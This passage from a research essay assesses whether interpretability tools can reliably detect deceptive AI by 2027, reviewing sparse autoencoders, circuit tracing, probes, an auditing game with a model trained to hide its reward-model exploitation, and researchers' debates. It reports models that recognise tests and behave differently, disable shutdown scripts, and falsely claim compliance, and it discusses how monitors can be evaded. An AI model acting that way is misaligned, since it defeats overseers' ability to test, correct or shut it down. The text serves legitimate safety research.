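Something like this is quite likely, because a deceptive model has a reason to hide its tendencies, unlike a model that is bad at arithmetic. Developers can also find many ordinary faults by talking to the model. Amodei wants interpretability largely because talking to a model is an unreliable way to detect deception, so a tool that found mainly ordinary faults could meet his goal and add little where he most needs help. It would still have some value if, for instance, it exposed gaps in the safeguards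 against misuse. But a clean result would be weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive, because, as *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* points out, the tool might simply have missed the deception.

### A version that people could check

Anthropic has written at least one safety goal in a form that is much easier to judge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes one for finding jailbreaks, with a target date, a group of outside testers to match, a report to make the comparison and a statement of how confident the company was. A similar version of Amodei's goal might look like this:

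| Amodei's words | What Anthropic would have to show |
|---|---|
| "by 2027" | It publishes the results by 31 December 2027, the more generous deadline |
| "model" | The test uses versions of its most capable model on general release |
| "problems" | Outsiders plant several kinds of flaw, including deception and power-seeking, and don't tell the investigators which |
| "most" | The investigators succeed with more than half of the kinds, and deception must be one of them |
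| "reliably" | For each of those kinds, they find the flaw in at least 9 of 10 affected models, and they raise false alarms on at most 1 in 20 sound models |
| "interpretability can … detect" | A team with the same time and budget but no access to the internals does clearly worse, and nobody has trained the models on the tools' results |

The thresholds are debatable, and requiring success with deception goes beyond the literal meaning of "most". The number of models tested also matters. If investigators found a flaw in 18 of 20 models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 percent. If they found one in 90 of 100, the range would narrow to 82 to 95 percent.

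Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Anthropic could partly make up for this by keeping a dated record of what its scans flag before each release. If someone later discovered a serious problem in a model, outsiders could check whether the scan had flagged it.

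## What results was the essay's optimism based on?

Amodei wrote that recent progress had made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He singled out two results that Anthropic had published in March 2025, one on circuits and one on the auditing game. The circuit work grew out of a May 2024 project that had found millions of features in one of the company's commercial models. These results reflect what was known in April 2025, and the tools have changed since then.

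Also in March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler tool on a practical safety task. Amodei doesn't mention this in the essay.

### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers first used a sparse autoencoder on a language model with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. They used activations from the middle of the model, partly because this took less computation and partly because they expected to find abstract ideas there. They trained three autoencoders of different sizes. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65 percent of the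 variation in the originals.

The researchers checked the meanings of four simple features by asking another Claude model to score about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the descriptions well, but weak ones were less exact. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded a little to other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model they were studying began to describe itself as the bridge.

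A feature for errors in computer code is better evidence for the method than the bridge is, because it tracked such errors in general and also affected what the model did about them. It responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages, and to other mistakes such as dividing by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When the researchers strengthened it, the model produced an error message for a program that worked. When they weakened it, the model predicted what a buggy program would have printed without the bug.

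These checks mostly show that a concept is present when its feature is strongly active. A detector also has to be active whenever the concept is present, which the researchers found harder to measure. A feature that was active for one lie in ten and never for true statements would score very well on these checks but would be a poor lie detector.

### How much of the model did this cover?

Amodei's figure of "over 30 million features" is the size of the largest autoencoder. Most of those features were what the researchers call "dead", meaning they were never active in the 10 million tokens used to check them.

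| Size of autoencoder | Share of features that were dead | Features still alive (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

The 12 million live features could cover at most about 1.2 percent of Amodei's billion concepts, rather than 3 percent. Some of the dead features might respond to very rare text, but the researchers learned nothing from them.

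Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. The rarer a concept was in the training text, the less likely it was to have a feature. As a rough rule, an autoencoder with N living features had an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appeared about once in N tokens. An even chance of finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore take about a billion living features.

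That would be very expensive. The computing cost depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data, and the researchers expected the data to grow in proportion to the features. Going from 12 million living features to a billion is an 83-fold increase, so the cost would rise by about

83 × 83 ≈ 6,900 times.

The estimate of a billion concepts is only an extrapolation, and it covers a single point in the model. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had, and they wrote that this "won't be tenable". Amodei mentions the estimate but not the computing power needed.

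Larger autoencoders also split concepts into narrower ones. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven. Someone looking for a deception feature might likewise find only one of many and miss lies that activate the others.

The researchers found features connected with deception, including one for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. They warned against reading much into this, since a model may have learned about lies without telling any. But in one test, they asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word is still in the conversation, and it claimed that it had. A feature for inner conflict was active just before it answered. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model gave the word and said that it could not forget it.

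This is a small example of what Amodei hopes for, because the researchers did not know in advance which feature to look for. But they already knew the answer was false. The feature also responds to people weighing a difficult choice, so its activity alone would not have shown that the model was being untruthful.

### How circuit tracing works

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described a method for tracing that process, developed on a small 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the paper that contains the Dallas example. The method has five steps.

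1. The researchers train a replacement for part of the model. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process it. The researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict the output of the neuron layers from their input. It does this with features, few of them active at once. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which 235 were active for an average token, and its predictions had an error of about 22 percent.

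2. They correct the replacement for the prompt they want to study. On its own, the small model's replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time, in a test that left out the easiest cases. The researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may get there in a different way.

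3. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced what. Its points are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections from step 2 and the possible outputs. A line between two points shows how much one contributed to the other.

4. They simplify the graph, which may have millions of lines even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential points, typically leaving about a tenth of them and losing about 20 percent of the explanation. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

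5. They test the result on the original model. If the graph shows that one group of features drives another, suppressing the first should weaken the second and change the answer accordingly.

The size of each contribution is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature for saying "Austin". Suppose also that a feature for naming a capital has an activation of 1 and a connection of 2, and that a correction adds 0.5. The total input to the "Austin" feature is

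(2 × 1.5) + (1 × 2) + 0.5 = 5.5,

and "Texas" supplies 3 of it. If suppressing "Texas" in the real model barely affected the "Austin" feature, the researchers would know that the graph was wrong.

One of their examples is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. They caution against neat explanations of the exact wrong answers. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the most obvious explanation of the 98.

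The method also showed Haiku planning ahead. The researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is striking for a system that produces one token at a time, though the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

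### What the graphs missed

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers were trying to explain behaviour they had picked out, most of it harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often their method would detect harmful behaviour.

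Some of the failures bear directly on safety. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused it. But the graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of corrections that nobody could interpret, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. People who try to get round a model's safeguards often use strange text like this, and the transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike what it was trained on.

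The graphs also don't explain attention, because the researchers copy the attention patterns without working out what produced them. They asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year.

Ameisen and colleagues checked more broadly whether the graphs described the real model. The strength of one feature's influence on another in a graph predicted fairly well the effect of removing the first feature from the model, with a correlation of 0.72. But when they made a change in both the replacement model and the original, the results diverged more with every layer, making predictions much worse many layers later. The method is therefore most trustworthy for short chains of reasoning, but a plan to deceive someone might involve a long one.

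Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged much of this themselves, writing that in a safety audit there was a "very significant likelihood our present method would miss the important safety-relevant computation". They thought that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce anyone's belief that a model was dangerous. They were optimistic about overcoming these limits but warned against exaggerating how ready the method was.

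### The auditing game

Anthropic described the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The planted flaw involved reward models, AI systems that score a model's answers during training so that people don't have to score them all. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the original researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing this. Four teams of people then investigated it. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the research, told VentureBeat (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*) that the company wanted to be ready before models had hidden objectives "in a scary way in practice".

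Amodei doesn't claim that the successful teams that used interpretability tools did better than the others, or that they would have failed without the tools. The critic who disputed his claim about deception raised this problem, saying that, as they understood it, interpretability had shown no obvious advantage over other techniques in the game.

One of the researchers behind the game has conceded part of this, saying that semantic search, an ordinary technique that finds text by its meaning, had proved a good baseline, or simple method that a new one ought to beat. Along with similar results elsewhere, this suggested to the researcher that interpretability beats simple methods on fewer tasks than people had thought, and is therefore a less important line of research.

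The objection therefore holds against the way Amodei uses the game. A team that found the flaw with a sparse autoencoder showed that the tool can help, but not that it was necessary. Looking inside the model could matter more when a flaw arises by accident, because semantic search works only if there is revealing text to find, and an accidental flaw might leave none.

The game also provides little evidence about reliability. Unlike real auditors, the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and because there was only one model, nobody could measure false alarms. Even if all four teams had succeeded, the true success rate for similar teams could plausibly have been anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. Anthropic's researchers have since built a much larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which has 56 models with hidden behaviours.

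Lindsey and colleagues provide better evidence of what internal tools could add. They traced circuits in a model with the same kind of hidden goal and found that features for reward-model biases were active whenever it was acting as an assistant, even in conversations where the biases were irrelevant. When a user asked about law schools, for instance, the model listed some and then changed the subject. It reminded the user to call the emergency number 911 in 42 percent of 50 samples and to vote in 56 percent. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, these figures fell to 6 percent and zero.

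Nobody had trained the model to mention 911. It had been rewarded for satisfying other biases, such as the one about voting, and the same features helped produce both reminders. So the researchers had found part of a general tendency, not just a set of separately learned behaviors. But these features didn't fully explain the model's behavior. When it recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence behind that answer bypassed them. Training seemed to have created a separate habit of putting chocolate in recipes.

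The researchers knew about the hidden goal before they looked for it. Their work shows that circuits can help explain a known flaw, whereas Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect flaws that nobody knows about.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained their detectors on some requests and tested them on others that used new jailbreaks, because a detector that recognises only the jailbreaks it was trained on is of little use.

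The researchers compared two kinds of probe, one using a small number of features from a sparse autoencoder and the other using the model's ordinary activations. They had thought the first might work better on new jailbreaks, because a probe built from a few recognisable features might be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set. For example, if all the harmful training examples happened to mention a character in a play, an ordinary probe might learn to react to plays.

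Instead, the ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and those built from autoencoder features did worse. Partly because of this, the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders less priority for the time being.

Other researchers found much the same on different tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, at first thought sparse autoencoders were promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. They add that sparse autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat simple ones, even in difficult conditions. It also warns that how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is. The evidence is not fully independent,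 since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

These results count against autoencoders more than against Amodei's goal. A probe also uses a model's internals, so a nearly perfect probe for harmful requests is a success for interpretability in the broad sense. It would count towards a target of detecting most problems, and it takes much less compute than an autoencoder with millions of features.

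But the test suited probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Templeton and colleagues had compared features with probes made from only a handful of examples. These probes were impossible to interpret, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where features succeeded. The team wasn't sure that the features' advantage would matter in practice. The two findings are compatible, since a simple probe may be the better tool for detecting a known danger even if a sparse autoencoder helps researchers notice dangers they weren't looking for.

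That leaves sparse autoencoders with the narrower task of finding forms of deception that nobody has described yet, though this task is important to Amodei. In April 2025, the best public evidence that they could do this came from the auditing game, where a simpler method had also done well.

### Was interpretability "on the verge"?

The evidence supported a good part of Amodei's excitement. Researchers could use features to explain some of a commercial model's answers and then change those answers in predictable ways. The interventions matter most, because they rule out the suspicion that researchers were only imagining meaning in the activations. Within two months of the essay, Anthropic also released its circuit-tracing tools for use on other companies' open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

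The evidence did not support the claim that the field was close to cracking interpretability, if that means diagnosing a model's problems reliably. Amodei would have needed evidence that the tools find most of a model's flaws, including ones nobody planted, and that people without the tools find clearly fewer. No such evidence was public. His own researchers estimated that they succeeded on about a quarter of prompts and thought they had found a tiny fraction of the features, and the best test of flaw-finding involved a single model.

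Amodei may have meant something weaker, since he calls the remaining task "Herculean" in his next sentence and expects the full "MRI" to take five to ten years. He may have thought the field had found the right approach and mainly needed to extend it. But the DeepMind results gave reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders were the right approach, and the essay would have been more convincing if he had addressed them.

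Extending the approach also required new ideas, not just more computing power. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding features made their graphs more complete, but with diminishing returns, and that the largest gain came from a new transcoder design. Explaining attention, which the graphs failed to do, needed a new idea too. The field had recently been producing new ideas quickly, as Amodei could fairly reply, but that pace is a weak basis for a deadline.

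## Did researchers think the target could be met?

Two replies mentioned Amodei's essay by name within three weeks of its publication. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that interpretability could become reliable enough to guarantee safety, while Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubted that mechanistic interpretability would work at all. Neither reply includes a probability that Anthropic will meet its 2027 goal. The later arguments concern the wider research programme rather than the essay, but they are also relevant to whether Anthropic can meet the goal.

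### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Nanda had done much to popularise mechanistic interpretability, but in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* he argues against a case for it that he once believed. According to this argument, developers should examine a model's internal processes because a deceptive model would find them much harder to fake than its answers. Nanda calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make the argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and assume that interpretability would meet it.

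He first read Amodei as saying that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. He later added a note admitting that Amodei doesn't explicitly claim this in the essay. But he also rejects the weaker claim he still finds there, that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

Nanda's first reason is that the tools introduce errors of their own. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a model's activations only approximately. Researchers also lack a ground truth, meaning an independent record of what the model was thinking that they could check an explanation against. And it is far harder to show that a model contains no deceptive circuit than to find one. Nanda asks whether someone would have to understand 90 percent, 99 percent or 99.99 percent of the model to rule one out.

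Researchers who understood 99 percent of a model could still have much more than a 1 percent chance of having missed a deceptive circuit. The chance would be 1 percent if the circuit were equally likely to be anywhere in the model, but researchers tend to understand the common and simple parts first, and a circuit that the model rarely uses is more likely to be in the remainder.

One commenter answered that a developer who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Another objected that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda worried that the 99.9 percent would include a very long list of small rules, and that nobody could say what might emerge from combining them. But he granted that the plan might help if anyone could carry it out.

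Nanda's standard is much stricter than Amodei's. Anthropic's goal is to detect "most" problems by 2027, whereas Nanda is writing mainly about superintelligent systems and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He could therefore be right about superintelligence even if Anthropic met its goal. In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reader pointed to probes from Apollo Research that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99 percent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. He thought they might do so on a well-studied model, in an area where researchers know the right answers.

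### Interpretability as one layer

Nanda still wants researchers to pursue interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch deception that other methods miss. The other methods include having one model read another's written reasoning, questioning several copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. Developers could also edit a model's reasoning so that it believes it has already ruled out being in a test.

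Some invented numbers show why it matters that the layers fail in different cases. Suppose that reading the written reasoning catches 80 percent of deceptive plans and a probe catches 60 percent. If the two methods miss plans independently, the share that escapes both is

0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

If the probe catches only plans that the readers would have caught, it adds nothing and 20 percent still escape. Reaching Nanda's 99.9 percent would take five independent methods that each catch 80 percent, since four would still miss about 1 plan in 600. Real methods are unlikely to be that independent, because a deceptive model would have a reason to evade all of them.

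A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, agreed with most of this but thought Nanda relied too much on written reasoning, because the models that most need watching may reason in a form people cannot read. Another commenter suspected that behavioural methods look strong in experiments only because nobody has trained the experimental models to seem friendly, as companies do with the models they sell. Nanda accepted this point in principle. The first objection has since grown stronger. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

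Nanda also made an exception to his pessimism, which could matter a great deal for a deadline. He felt unable to predict what would happen if many very capable AI systems did interpretability research themselves. He thought this was reasonably likely before superintelligence and might produce breakthroughs.

In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda was gloomier about the field's original ambition. According to Wiblin's introduction, Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but in a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he adds that he doesn't expect anything else to guarantee it either. This weakens his post as a case against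 Amodei's priorities, because the lack of a guarantee is no reason to prefer the alternatives if they can't give one either.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers study AI models at the wrong level. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The two compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists do not follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver often can't say why he chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences shaped the choice.

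Their second argument is that an advanced model is too large to be explained accurately in a form that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might take up less than a kilobyte, so the model would have to be shrunk by a factor of about a billion. If so short an explanation were accurate, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. The details that a short explanation leaves out are the rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

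They also think the field has a poor record. Besides sparse autoencoders, which DeepMind had just made a lower priority, they describe several methods that looked promising but failed when researchers tested them.

| Method | What it seemed to offer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, from 2015 | Pictures of what each neuron in an image model responds to | Neurons often responded to several unrelated things |
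| Saliency maps | The parts of an image that led to a decision | A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when layers of the model were set to random values |
| Finding the sentences that most activate a neuron in the language model BERT | A clear meaning for the neuron | A 2021 paper found that the meaning disappeared when researchers used a different set of sentences |
| Tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in 2023 | The components behind one task | It took months, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly |

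Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale the work down.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls this kind of complaint unfair, though he doesn't respond to their article. He lists improvements that came from interpretability. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of tracing an image model's decisions to find a better classifier, and the discovery of a kind of circuit called an induction head later led to better designs for language models. These examples refute the claim that the research has had no practical use. But they are improvements in what AI can do, so they don't show that interpretability can find a dangerous flaw, and such improvements can speed up the race Amodei worries about.

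The best reply to the argument about size is that nobody needs an explanation of the whole model. Claude 3.5 Haiku is enormous, but researchers could explain in a few sentences how it worked out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. A detector doesn't have to be understandable, because a program can run it on every answer. The steering experiments of 2024 and 2025 are a reply to the table's lesson about saliency maps, because they changed models' answers in predictable ways. The point about rare cases is harder to dismiss, because nobody had shown that features keep their meaning in situations unlike those the researchers examined.

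Hendrycks and Hiscott's recommendation is closer to Amodei's target than their title suggests. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is comparing his own method with its rival. In their AI Frontiers article, they point out that an MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so an "MRI for AI" might look more like representation engineering than circuit tracing. A detector built that way would still examine the model's internal activity and could count towards the 2027 goal.

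### Why DeepMind's team changed its aim

In early December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that it and others had made disappointing progress toward that goal. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a model, others partly take over, which hides what the first one did. Current models also reason at length and use tools over many steps, and most existing methods struggle with such behaviour.

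The team now thinks a model has some readable structure, which explains the main influences on its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter. Nearly all the field's successes have come from studying the readable structure. This view is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases, but the team draws a milder conclusion. It wants to find out how useful understanding the readable structure alone can be.

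To avoid fooling itself, the team ties its projects to a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to making very advanced AI safe. It measures progress with a proxy task, a test that researchers can run on today's models. The team spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate, but says it learned little from the accuracy scores about whether the autoencoders were useful, and far more from trying them on practical tasks.

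Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The researchers needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Subtracting the direction could itself have caused the misalignment if the direction also contained something about misbehaviour, but Nanda's team doubts this.

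The team also says that looking inside a model isn't always more rigorous than reading what it writes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. From its written reasoning, the researchers guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and it always complied. (Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with such a sentence.)

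### When a proxy stops working

Google DeepMind acknowledges that a proxy task can mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" might get an excellent score but miss strategic deception. The team tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the task when it no longer reflects their real goal.

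A reviewer objected in June 2026 that the team doesn't say how anyone would notice, or who should check and when. Suppose that 90 percent of one model's lies come with an explicit thought about lying, and a detector catches exactly those, so it scores 90 percent. If only 20 percent of the next model's lies come with such a thought, the detector will catch only 20 percent of them. Its score on the old examples will still be 90 percent, so the researchers can't tell from that score that the detector has become less reliable.

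Researchers could collect new examples from each new model, but they would still have to recognise the lies without the detector's help. They can't replace this check by testing the detector against the real goal, because that goal concerns future models that nobody can study yet. Anthropic would have the same problem if it judged its 2027 goal by a test designed for older models.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that measuring progress by tasks crowds out understanding. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than behavioural ones but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so work survives only if it beats the simpler method, whether or not anyone learned from it. Nanda's team has a partial answer, that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by having researchers predict which small change to a prompt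 will stop a model from deceiving people. But researchers still have an incentive to choose tasks that give quick results. Lindsey's team, whose work provided the main example, uses proxy tasks mostly as a final check and spends longer exploring first.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older ambition within days, speaking only for himself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares behavioural experiments to fixing a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and together they may suggest the wrong explanation. He compares interpretability to a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program directly and can expose several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, and argues that someone who knows why a safety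 method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

Gao disputes the idea that interpretability researchers can't measure their progress. They can write an explanation of when a feature is active, use only that explanation to predict its activations, and run the model with the predictions in place of the real activations. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation was good. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, but he sees that as room to improve.

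As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. In 2022 researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though it did so in new models that it trained to be easy to interpret. He guesses that the method could be extended to existing models.

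A sceptical commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that being certain of even one answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete evidence, the commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited because using a warning signal pushes models to learn to hide it. A deeper understanding might withstand more of this pressure and let developers correct a problem at its source.

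This is a good reason to keep funding the ambitious work, but it gives little support to a 2027 deadline. Gao's suggested next milestone is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, and he says complete understanding may be impossible. His defender calls a research agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* is more confident and predicts that the necessary tools will arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use, but Goodfire sells interpretability and has an interest in people believing this.

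Anthropic's Chris Olah described the long-term hope for interpretability two years before the essay, in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He presented the work of the time as a foundation and said the exciting possibilities depended on overcoming existing obstacles. His team was concentrating on one obstacle, superposition. In the autumn of 2026, other researchers argued that superposition was a much smaller obstacle than the field had thought.

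### The dispute over single neurons

Amodei's essay relies on superposition to explain why researchers need sparse autoencoders. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study the model directly, without the autoencoder's errors or the enormous resources needed to find a billion features.

Cammarata, who estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, explains the apparent mixtures differently. In his account, a neuron starts responding to related things as it develops during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron combined unrelated things at random. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it was detecting a V shape that they share.

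In that image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, superposition should have remained in a model of the same size.

His figure for Qwen3-32B is much less certain. He calls the audits preliminary and says the result depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations he includes. About 7 percent of the neurons had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and cruder tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

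In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in the parts of a model chosen to process it. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error when testing other models. The share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed still grew. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to explain an answer, because each of those neurons may be part of the explanation.

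At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap challenged the superposition account from another direction. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire, but Shone and Dunlap also studied what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". So a neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have a single function. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts.

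Other researchers were less impressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Potts called it little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Cammarata himself said he wasn't offering a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

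Cammarata's 90 percent is an estimate of how many parts of a model have a recognisable job, while Hilton's 0.01 percent refers to how much of the model's working anyone understands. The two figures are compatible, because someone could recognise the job of nearly every part without knowing why the model behaves as it does.

Even a remainder of 2 to 4 percent could hide a great deal. In a model with a million neurons, it would amount to 40,000 to 80,000 cases if each neuron's positive and negative activations count separately. Nanda's question about proving a negative therefore applies here too. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes instead, and a researcher who examined too few texts could overlook the second meaning.

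testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, presses a similar point, recalling that the field set out to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. The BERT neuron in Hendrycks and Hiscott's article seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers changed the sentences. A good description of what neurons do in ordinary text may not hold when a model meets a situation that nobody thought to test.

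### Useful evidence and reliable assurance

Nobody in these arguments denies that a model's internals can provide useful evidence. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to read and change activations, though at a different level. DeepMind's team left reverse-engineering because it thought other methods would provide more of this evidence, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction.

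Researchers disagree about whether this evidence can ever justify confidence that a model is safe. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about this in the comments on Google DeepMind's article. Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thinks many partial measures could prevent a catastrophe, although people might not be able to tell in advance that they would. Ngo, an independent researcher, thinks that approach relies on luck. He wants more scientific work, partly because, if it succeeds, people will know in advance.

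Amodei's goal for 2027 falls between these positions. Nothing Nanda and his team have argued rules out a screening tool that finds most of the familiar faults in a well-studied model. But Amodei mainly wants interpretability to catch a deceptive model that behaves well when tested, and for that developers would need something closer to the assurance Ngo asks for. Nanda doubts that current research will provide it, and Gao's defender is thinking of ten years of work rather than two.

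## How much can the tools detect as of late 2026?

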